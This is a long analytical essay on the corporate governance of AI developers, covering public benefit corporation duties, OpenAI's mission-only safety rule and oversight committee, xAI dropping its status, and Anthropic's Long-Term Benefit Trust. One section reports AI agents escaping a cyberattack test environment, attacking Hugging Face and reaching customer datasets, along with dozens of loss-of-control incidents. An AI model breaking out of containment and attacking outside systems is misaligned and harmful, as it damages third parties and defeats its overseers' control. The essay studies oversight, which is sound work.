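The current version gives directors a better argument for caution, because avoiding a catastrophe matters more to humanity's long-term benefit than releasing a product a few months sooner. The word "responsibly" supports that argument too. But developing AI is part of the stated benefit, so a director would find it hard to cite the clause as a reason to stop altogether. The longer horizon also makes the promise harder to check, because nobody will know for decades whether a release in 2026 was good for humanity.

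Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its corporate form gives its board "legal latitude" to weigh externalities alongside stockholders' financial interests, for example when deciding whether to deploy an AI system. The company also acknowledges that this form permits such balancing without making directors directly accountable to other stakeholders, which is partly why it set up the trust.

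According to CNA, Anthropic warned investors in its 2026 prospectus that its board might not resolve conflicts among the three interests in shareholders' favour, and that the law protects directors who make informed, disinterested decisions. The company also could not assure investors that it would achieve its "Company Purpose". That phrase appears 42 times in the 318-page document, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

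These warnings make it harder for investors to complain later that they weren't told the company might give up profit, but they don't oblige the company to protect the hospital. A company can say in its prospectus that it may delay a release without committing to do so, and a reader can't tell from the text how much money Anthropic would be willing to lose.

The prospectus offers a few hints about how cautious the board will be. It calls safety work "resource-intensive" with unclear returns, and says this work competes for limited funds with computing power and expensive staff, as Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports. It gives no figure for safety spending, though Anthropic had separately said that safety work took about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely in *Anthropic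 Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to sound as normal as possible. If he is right, the prospectus, which was written to sell shares, may understate the board's caution.

The Los Angeles Times column compares Anthropic's stated purpose to "Don't be evil", the motto Google displayed when it went public in 2004 and that, in the columnist's view, gave way to commercial pressure. The comparison is a little unfair because Anthropic's stated purpose changes its directors' legal duties, which Google's motto never did. How much this difference matters depends on whether anyone could win a lawsuit over those duties.

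### Either decision would probably survive in court

Suppose the developer in the release example is a listed public benefit corporation. Its directors read the testers' report, question the safety staff and spend an afternoon considering how each option would affect stockholders, hospitals, patients and the stated benefit. They own stock but have no other personal interest in the outcome. The minutes record all this.

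If the directors vote to delay, a stockholder with $2 million in shares may sue over the lost $3 billion. The suit would almost certainly fail because the directors were informed and disinterested, and a sensible person could accept that cost to halve the risk of a catastrophe. They could even say openly that they expected stockholders to end up poorer and delayed to protect the hospitals, an admission that would be legally risky for Alphabet's directors.

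If the same directors instead vote to release the model now, a stockholder who cares about safety may sue, but would probably lose for the same reasons. Showing that outsiders stood to lose more than stockholders gained would not help much, because the directors had to consider the outsiders' interests but not put them first.

Harm to outsiders, however large, might never matter at this stage if courts treat the sound-judgment condition as a test for waste, as Cook did. They would ask what the company got in return, and a developer that sells a dangerous model always gets something. A future judge could read the condition more literally and ask whether any sensible person would risk thousands of lives for a trivial profit. Cook had no reason to consider that question because MPower's financing endangered nobody.

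The directors would have less legal protection if they had never asked about the hospital, or if one of them owned a firm that would sell the company computing power for the release. In practice, they would lose this protection if they knowingly approved a release that broke a safety law, because the duty to balance three interests does not allow them to act illegally.

### Freedom to protect outsiders or freedom from accountability

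Supporters of the public benefit corporation can argue that it lets directors consider more than price when a company is for sale. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Boston 25 News the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by rejecting it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. At a public benefit corporation, they could have weighed that concern against the price. Similarly, the directors of an AI developer organised in this form could accept $48 billion from a bidder who would keep the safety team over $50 billion from one who would disband it. The MPower decision strongly supports this reading.

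This corporate form also lets directors be honest about their reasons. A board that wants to protect a third party, such as a hospital, no longer has to invent a commercial reason, and a director can raise concerns about outsiders without a lawyer telling her to talk about the company's brand instead. This may affect what boards discuss, even if it never affects a court case.

The case against the form is that a director who answers to three groups can always justify disappointing one by pointing to another. This seems to have happened at MPower, where the directors let two lenders take nearly 85% of the company over the protests of stockholders who held more than half of the shares. The directors then relied on a statute about public benefit, although nobody had shown that they had considered the students.

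This example is weaker than it looks. Cook wrote that he would "almost certainly" have dismissed the claim anyway under two protections that ordinary corporations also have: a new Delaware statute on deals that independent directors approve, and MPower's charter clause excusing directors from damages. The claim failed mainly because of what the stockholders conceded.

The two readings are compatible because they apply to different boards. The form removes a real legal obstacle for directors who want to protect outsiders, especially in a sale. Other directors must now consider outsiders too, but they can satisfy that duty with a careful meeting and good minutes. The form gives the hospital no power to hold the board to account for safety, while taking away some of stockholders' power to hold it to account for profit. Whether the hospital is better off therefore depends largely on who the directors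 are.

### How a company can give up the status

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, which has its own version of the form. The company's stated aim was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required it to publish an annual report on its impact, with an outside assessment, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

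In May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI, xAI ended its status as a public benefit corporation by filing papers with Nevada's secretary of state, as MediaPost reported in *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, citing CNBC. The company did not announce the change. According to a summary of the CNBC report on Dailymotion, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology discovered it, and xAI had never published an impact report. In May 2025, Musk's lawyer was still describing xAI as a public benefit corporation in court filings against OpenAI.

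People outside the company could not vote on the change and apparently did not know about it for at least a year. By the time xAI came under investigation over Grok's sexualized images, its directors no longer had any duty to balance profit against the interests of the people depicted. The duty might not have prevented the images, but the annual reports would have given critics something to compare with the company's conduct.

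Delaware once made it harder for a company to drop its status as a public benefit corporation. Section 363 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still covered the votes needed for certain charter amendments and mergers. A guide to the form hosted by the Association of American Law Schools (AALS, 2021) has an appendix on when the section required a two-thirds vote. The Delaware General Assembly's act creating the form also let stockholders in some cases demand a court-appraised price for their shares. The current section 363 concerns only mergers with nonprofits. A Delaware company can now drop the status through an ordinary charter amendment, which normally requires a board proposal and the votes of a majority of the stock, unless its charter sets a stricter requirement. It can also drop the status by merging into an ordinary corporation.

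A company with publicly traded shares could not do this as quietly as xAI did, because it would have to tell its stockholders and hold a vote. According to KSL, Anthropic's filing keeps directors bound by the public benefit provisions even if the trust's special share passes to someone who does not share the company's mission. But directors are bound only while those provisions remain in the charter, and the hospital has no say in whether they are removed.

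## OpenAI's rule that safety decisions must ignore shareholders' money

OpenAI's commercial company is also a public benefit corporation, but its charter replaces the balancing duty with a stricter rule on safety and security issues, where directors may consider only the company's mission. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. A committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can also stop a release.

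As written, this rule protects the hospital better than the balancing duty does. But in the rule's first year, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems.

### How two attorneys general obtained the rule

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary to raise money, and the subsidiary's operating agreement put OpenAI's mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself, while the nonprofit would concentrate on charity in fields such as health care and education.

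The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to stop this, because they supervise the nonprofit's use of its charitable assets. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She began a review in October 2024 and coordinated it with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. After prompting from both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

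That month, Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by former OpenAI staff, lawyers and advocacy groups, pointed out to the attorneys general that the nonprofit's control of the company would not be enough to put the mission first. The company's directors would owe the balancing duty whoever appointed them. If they chose profit over the mission, the nonprofit could dismiss them, but their replacements would owe the same duty and might have to make the same choice. The campaign therefore wanted the charter to put the mission above stockholders' interests.

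The attorneys general got OpenAI to disregard shareholders' financial interests only in decisions about safety and security. OpenAI accepted this rule in the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection on very similar terms the next day. The old operating agreement put the mission first in every decision, but the new company can balance it against profit in other decisions, such as how to price ChatGPT. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the new rule critical but regretted that it did not explicitly cover lobbying, where the company's commercial interests may also conflict with the mission.

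### What the clause forbids

On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The memorandum describes the clause as consistent with section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which puts the board in charge of the company unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. Laster cited the same section in the Meta case to explain how a charter could redirect directors' duties towards diversified investors.

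A stockholder might still challenge the clause, because section 365(a) requires balancing and a charter may not contradict Delaware law. OpenAI could answer that section 141(a) allows the exception. That answer seems reasonable, and two attorneys general relied on the clause. But the MPower decision does not settle the question, because it concerned ordinary balancing.

In the release example, directors with a balancing duty may let the stockholders' $2.8 billion loss outweigh the harm to outsiders. OpenAI's directors must ignore that loss and should instead compare the harm with what humanity would lose by getting the model later.

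Money can still affect the decision indirectly, because it pays for computing power and safety research. A director could argue that losing $3 billion would let a careless rival overtake OpenAI, which would be bad for humanity. OpenAI's directors can apparently pursue profit as a means to the mission, much as Alphabet's may protect the hospital as a means to profit. A court would struggle to tell whether an OpenAI director's argument of this kind was sincere or a pretext.

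The rule is also hard to apply to the nonprofit's own wealth. The nonprofit owned about 26% of the company after the restructuring, so a $2.8 billion loss would cost it roughly $0.7 billion that it could otherwise spend on curing diseases. Directors must ignore that cost because it affects a stockholder's financial interest, but they must also consider it because it reduces the resources available for the mission. The memorandum doesn't explain which requirement takes priority.

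The words "any other interest" also exclude the hospital's separate interests. Under the mission-only rule, the directors may consider the hospital only as part of humanity, so they could sincerely accept a serious risk to it for the sake of larger benefits elsewhere.

### The committee that can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the board of the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. In that role, its members owe their duties to the nonprofit, the mission and the public, not to the commercial company's investors. The nonprofit's board set out the committee's powers in a written consent in September 2024, and the memorandum calls for a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has published neither the consent nor the contract, but the memorandum makes clear that the committee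 oversees both the development and the release of models.

OpenAI also has an internal policy on dangerous capabilities, called the Preparedness Framework, which sets risk thresholds and the safeguards that a model needs at each level. If the model in the release example passes and the chief executive approves it, the SSC can still demand better filters or halt the release, because the memorandum lets it act even where the thresholds would permit release. This power is useful when a danger appears that nobody anticipated when the thresholds were written. But the published terms don't specify any circumstances in which the committee must use it.

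The chair of the SSC cannot sit on the commercial company's board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, has held the post since before the restructuring. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever information its directors receive, including anything extra on safety and security. But if engineers never tell the directors about a failed safeguard, these rights won't bring it to Kolter's attention, and the SSC would have to find out by asking.

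Asking good questions takes time and staff. The company must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement. But Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence by September that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the SSC's members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the commercial company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so the remark may be weak evidence of how he sees the committee. The description was still odd, because the nonprofit can stop the company from releasing its products.

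### Who can enforce the mission

| Who | What they can do | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's attorney general | Sue over the memorandum and supervise the nonprofit's directors | The memorandum does not specify what a court could order |
| Delaware's attorney general | Act for the nonprofit's beneficiaries | Has much less authority over the commercial company's board |
| OpenAI Foundation | Use the SSC's powers and remove the company's directors | Most of its directors also sit on the company's board |
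| Other stockholders | Sue over the balancing duty if they own 2% of the shares | The mission-only rule tells directors to ignore these stockholders' money |
| The hospital | Sue the company over its own injury | Cannot enforce the rule |

The attorneys general could intervene if the SSC let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons, as Not For Private Gain argued in 2025. They have regular opportunities to ask, since senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter and members of a nonprofit committee twice a year. But it would be hard to prove what the SSC's members had considered. Not For Private Gain wanted the states to require the committee to record its reasons in writing at the time of each important decision. That would help a good deal, but the memorandum doesn't require it.

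OpenAI could not abandon the rule as easily as xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation. The rule is in the charter article that states the mission, and the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to amend that article. The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the mission, and Delaware is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in governance.

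Elon Musk, who donated $38 million to OpenAI in its early years, tried to enforce its original purpose in court. In 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, for breach of charitable trust, asking the court to remove both men and undo the restructuring. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed, as Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*. Such a claim had to be filed within three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

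*Musk v. Altman* did not decide whether OpenAI had been faithful to its mission, though the company's lawyer said after the verdict that it would remain so. The case also did not decide whether a donor who sued in time could enforce the mission-only rule, which did not exist when Musk sued. Musk said he would appeal. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes a judge who appears very reluctant to undo the work of public officials. For now, outsiders who want the mission enforced mostly have to persuade an attorney general.

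### Which decisions count as safety decisions

The rule applies to "safety and security issues", and OpenAI has not published how it interprets that phrase. Under the memorandum, the phrase includes everything the SSC does in that role, but this does little to clarify it, because the committee's approval right also covers actions "relating to safety and security".

The rule must cover a decision to release a model that helps people break into computers, but other cases are harder to classify. If the board moves a tenth of OpenAI's computing power from safety research to a new product, it may regard that as a budget decision, although the shift could endanger more people than a single release. Not For Private Gain has also asked whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

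Directors who want to consider shareholders' money have an incentive to classify a decision as commercial. A very broad definition of a safety decision would leave the balancing duty with hardly any role, since almost anything an AI developer does can affect safety. A published list of examples would remove much of the uncertainty, even if some cases remained debatable.

It is also unclear whether the rule binds executives. The memorandum describes a clause about the company's board, but the chief executive or his alternate normally makes the release decision. Altman is also a director, but an alternate might not be. In its May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain asked for a duty explicitly covering officers, but the published description doesn't mention them. If the clause binds only directors, an executive could approve a release partly for the revenue, unless the board or the SSC stepped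 in.

### When the mission favours release

A board that ignores profit may still want to release the model early. OpenAI's mission is to make AGI benefit humanity, which includes both patients who need a better diagnosis and patients whose records might leak. In the release example, the delay prevents $5 billion in expected harm. If the delay would also deprive doctors, engineers and other users of $6 billion in benefits, a director who cared only about humanity could reasonably vote against it.

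OpenAI's leaders have also argued that broad access makes AI safer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the future will be safer if power is widely distributed and more people can help society adapt. They compared AI to cars, which society made safer through better roads and seat belt laws instead of stopping people from driving. OpenAI (2026) also lists democratization first among the five principles in its public policy agenda.

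This argument is fairly strong for a model that helps defenders about as much as attackers. It is much weaker for one that could help cause an irreversible disaster, because society could not learn from the accident and then pass the equivalent of a seat belt law. Directors can't use the mission-only rule to determine which kind of model they have. They have to rely on their beliefs about AI, and the people who run an AI company probably think better of its products than most people do.

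Critics have worried about the wording of OpenAI's mission. In its tax filing for 2023, OpenAI said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It dropped the word "safely" in its filing for 2024, as a scholar of nonprofits noticed in The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. The change may reveal something about OpenAI's priorities, but it probably has little legal effect on the rule, because the memorandum defines the mission by the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not its tax forms.

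OpenAI's stated principles clearly favour holding back in one situation. In the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from its legal charter, the company promises to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. The memorandum requires the company to publish these principles and describes them as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. But the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain argues that it would have to be there to be legally binding.

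The nonprofit also has a financial reason to prefer speed. Besides its shares, it holds a warrant that will give it more if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias the SSC's release decisions. The SSC's members don't get the extra shares themselves, so the temptation is weaker than it would be for an executive with stock options. But a director who is proud of the nonprofit's work on disease might easily believe that a faster-growing OpenAI is better for humanity.

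### Directors who sit on both boards

By October 2026 the nonprofit's board had 11 members, nine of whom also sat on the commercial company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics of the restructuring. When the company's board sets prices, the balancing duty requires these nine directors to consider stockholders' money. When it considers the safety of a release, they must ignore that money, including the $3 billion they may have seen in a sales forecast an hour earlier. They then review their own decision, because as directors of the nonprofit they supervise the company's board.

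Directors of a parent company often sit on a subsidiary's board as well, and a director who knows the business may ask better questions than an outsider would. But nonprofit control is meant to give someone the power to overrule the company's directors when they are wrong, and directors who sit on both boards are unlikely to overrule themselves. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in 2023, though he returned within days.

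To address the problem, the attorneys general required directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their duties to each. They also required the nonprofit to have, within a year of the restructuring, a second director, in addition to the SSC's chair, who doesn't sit on the company's board. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, which may help directors remember which duty applies but can't stop them from wanting the company to succeed.

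Some directors have other business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that director Adam D'Angelo held shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. The mission-only rule excludes every interest except the mission, so it also forbids directors to consider these interests in safety decisions, but a director with such ties would have to be unusually honest with himself to comply.

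### Two delays and the Hugging Face intrusion

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers comes from the Musk trial. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model, and that its requests for more information before a final review had delayed other models. He also said that nobody at the company had pushed back. He was under oath, so this is better evidence than a press release. However, *Not For Private Gain* notes that when and why the committee stepped in remain secret. Outsiders therefore can't tell a two-day delay to finish paperwork from a two-month delay that lost OpenAI a large contract.

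In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The test environment should have kept them off the internet, but AI agents running on the models got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and Hugging Face found they had gained access to five customer datasets. OpenAI realized its models were responsible only after Hugging Face reported the attack. It disclosed its role on 21 July and later called the incident a "warning shot".

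In June, OpenAI's staff had already linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and the company resumed testing three days later. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not run its usual monitoring of the models' reasoning during these tests.

Models still under test attacked Hugging Face, including one that OpenAI had not released, so the release example is wrong to assume that outsiders are safe until release. The SSC's authority covers development, so it could have required stronger isolation or stopped the tests. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee or the company's directors about the warnings in June and early July. The rule governs what directors may consider, so it can't protect anyone from a danger they never hear about. OpenAI has since said that the SSC is overseeing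 the investigation.

Not For Private Gain rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of this and other incidents. The intrusion shows that OpenAI had poor control of its tests, but directors can supervise tests badly while thinking only of humanity. Proving a breach would require evidence that they had considered something else, such as the cost of pausing. Without minutes or testimony, the public can't tell whether the board broke the rule or only made mistakes.

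### Paul Christiano and GPT-6.1 Astra

Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. He became the second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card* called the appointment the bare minimum and suggested it looked like a public relations move.

The timing may well have been about publicity, but Christiano is unlikely to approve releases without resistance. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) sees a "meaningful risk" that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities will lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He puts that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stresses that these estimates are subjective. He does not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk to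 an acceptable level. He also writes that his joining the board neither endorses nor criticizes OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by results that outsiders can verify.

That month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

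Both decisions are consistent with the mission-only rule. But OpenAI was also under investigation in California and preparing to sell shares to the public, and another intrusion could have hurt it badly. The board of an ordinary corporation could have shelved the model for those reasons alone. It is also unclear from Jain's explanation whether the SSC demanded that the model be shelved or the company's managers decided to shelve it themselves. The shelving is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but much weaker evidence that it did so because of the wording of its charter.

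The Preparedness Framework, which set the thresholds, dated from April 2025, before the restructuring, and contained no safeguards for models at its highest risk level, "critical". OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found that by September OpenAI had classed a model called Astra as critical for cyberattacks without updating the framework, and was improvising the safeguards. OpenAI had at least announced in August that it would revise the framework and slow its training in the meantime. This gap in the framework is another reason the SSC needs the power to stop a release that the thresholds allow.

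### California's lawsuit and the missing report

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the commercial company over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had told his investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these cases. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office argues that outsiders who rely on internet-connected computers should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments, a cost that economists call an externality.

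Bonta's lawsuit makes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. These have an advantage over the mission-only rule because he can win without proving what any director was thinking. He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court might count violations quite differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

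OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem since the attack. Other developers have had similar incidents, but that does not lessen the harm to Hugging Face. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from within the company.

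Separately, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, says that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had promised for its latest models, including on loss of control, and may have violated SB 53 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

The commercial company must also publish a report at least once a year showing its progress towards the mission. This was a valuable concession, because Delaware's statute doesn't require public reports. The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. No report had appeared by September 2026, and none seems to have appeared by early December. The memorandum sets no exact date, but a report due "at least annually" should presumably have come out by now.

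Not For Private Gain wants the report to define "safety and security" and explain how the SSC has used its powers. It also wants to know what OpenAI told the SSC before the Hugging Face attack. None of this would require the company to reveal how its models work, and the attorneys general could ask for the same information at their regular meetings.

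## Who appoints and removes the directors

Neither the hospital nor its patients can enforce the balancing duty or OpenAI's mission-only rule, and the people who can enforce them rarely have the evidence to win in court. Directors who neglect outsiders face little legal risk, but they can lose their seats. How a board treats the hospital therefore depends a good deal on who can replace the directors and what those people want.

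Anthropic gave much the same reason in 2023 for setting up its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. A director may be free to delay a release to protect the hospital, but at most companies the delay will cost money to the stockholders who decide whether she keeps her seat. She may lose money too, because directors often receive part of their pay in stock. Anthropic wanted a majority of its directors to answer to people who wouldn't lose money from a delay.

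Suppose the developer in the release example had Anthropic's owners. Delaying the release would leave the company $2.8 billion worse off. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold about 1.7 billion shares, roughly a tenth of the company, according to the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They would lose about $280 million, or $40 million each, while the trustees would lose nothing. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of this stock (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), so one who kept the pledge would personally lose about $8 million.

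Even $40 million is a small sum for a founder whose shares would be worth over $20 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the listing. A founder's stronger motive for speed is probably the fear of falling behind. Anthropic argues that it has to build frontier models to do effective safety research, and that commercial success helps pay for them. A founder who believes this may sincerely want an early release even if she has given away all her shares. The trustees have less reason to hurry, but they also gain nothing financially if their diligence prevents a disaster.

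### Seven seats at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust can fill only three of the seven seats by itself, though, according to Boston 25 News. It also nominates a fourth director, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

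Many descriptions of the trust date from before the listing, when the trust had more freedom. In October, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, described the earlier arrangement in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

| Who chooses | Seats before the listing | Seats since the listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trust alone | 4 | 3 |
| The trust, with the nominating committee's consent | 0 | 1 |
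| Common stockholders | 2 | 3, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes |
| Investors holding preferred stock | 1 | 0 |

The trust and the founders each act through one special share with no financial rights. The trust holds the only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove its directors but gives it no vote on general matters. Founder LLC, a company the seven founders own, holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. Public investors buy Class A shares, which have one vote each but together can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have the same financial rights as Class A shares but almost no votes.

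Each founder has one vote within Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides, although some decisions need more, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore does not control the founders' share by himself. If the founders can't reach a majority, their 50.1% is generally split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. So if the founders deadlocked over who should join the board, the ordinary stockholders would decide.

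The trust has five trustee seats, four of which were filled in October. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other three are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The first trustees, in 2023, included Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

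The lack of a safety specialist among the trustees may matter less than it seems, because their job is to choose directors, not inspect filters. A former central banker also has experience making unpopular decisions. But trustees who can't evaluate the testers' report must rely on others to judge whether the directors are doing a good job, and the best-informed people work for the company. Kevin Frazier, the legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called choosing five people for this role "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

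### If the trustees and the founders disagree

Suppose the trustees want to delay the release and the founders want to go ahead. The trustees can't order a delay, because Anthropic's filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, they can't dismiss the chief executive either. But they can replace their three directors with people who favour a delay.

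That gives them three votes out of seven. If the three directors the founders elected vote for the release, the seventh director decides, and the trust can't replace that person without the committee's consent. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on the committee. Nasdaq normally expects a committee of independent directors, but it exempts companies where one holder controls most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power, and has used the exemption to give a founder a say over the trust's fourth seat.

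The consent rule may sometimes help the trust. The founders apparently can't remove the seventh director alone, so one who sided with the trustees would be hard to dismiss and might be the most independent member of the board. The trust's best chance to influence a dispute is therefore to choose that person well before the dispute begins. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagreed with management would have to make the effort to remove directors, and might not be able to remove a majority.

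The trust didn't fully use its powers when it had more of them. Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had still not filled his seat in early October, according to loops. That left three directors whom the trust had chosen and three whom it hadn't, and the chief executive could break a tie under the charter. For about five months, the board lacked the majority of trust-chosen directors that the trust existed to provide. Perhaps good candidates were scarce, since Kreps seems to have left over a conflict of interest. The vacancy would still have been a problem if a dangerous model had been ready that summer.

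### Who can change or end the trust

Anthropic called its Long-Term Benefit Trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it. In 2023 the company described "failsafe" provisions under which a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained seats. The company's outside lawyers, who helped design the trust, also wrote about it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

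The size of the stockholder majority needed to abolish the trust remained secret. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Anthropic had never shown publicly that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The objection was fair, because if 60% of the stock had been enough, the largest investors and the founders might have been able to abolish the trust easily, whereas a requirement of 95% would have made it nearly permanent. In early October 2026 the charter still contained no override, so loops inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

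The listing changed who has the most influence. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees vote on certain special matters through Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, so those who keep all their stock have little formal influence over the trust's future. Public investors have at most 49.9% of the general vote and would presumably need the founders' support to change anything.

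This is an odd way to protect a supervisor, because it gives executives a part in deciding whether their overseers keep their powers. The founders include the chief executive and the president, whose work the trust's directors oversee. The two executives would need the support of other founders and the employees. But a trustee who planned to block something the whole company wanted would have to consider that the founders and employees might take the overseers' powers away.

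The trust's position will improve if the founders leave. If Founder LLC has fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. The employees' special shares expire at the same time. The trust keeps its seats, and the Class A holders elect the other directors. The board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, as KSL reports, so an investor couldn't replace all of the other directors in a single year.

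Mowshowitz expects this to happen well after the date by which Anthropic expects the most dramatic advances in AI. If he is right, the trust will be strongest only after the company has made the decisions the trust was created for. Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected the trust to deal mainly with extreme events, for example by considering whether the company's leaders evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks.

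### The dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled its commercial arm, and no investor could remove them. On 17 November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. About 700 of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year and supplied it with computing power. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. All but one of the directors who had dismissed him eventually lost their seats.

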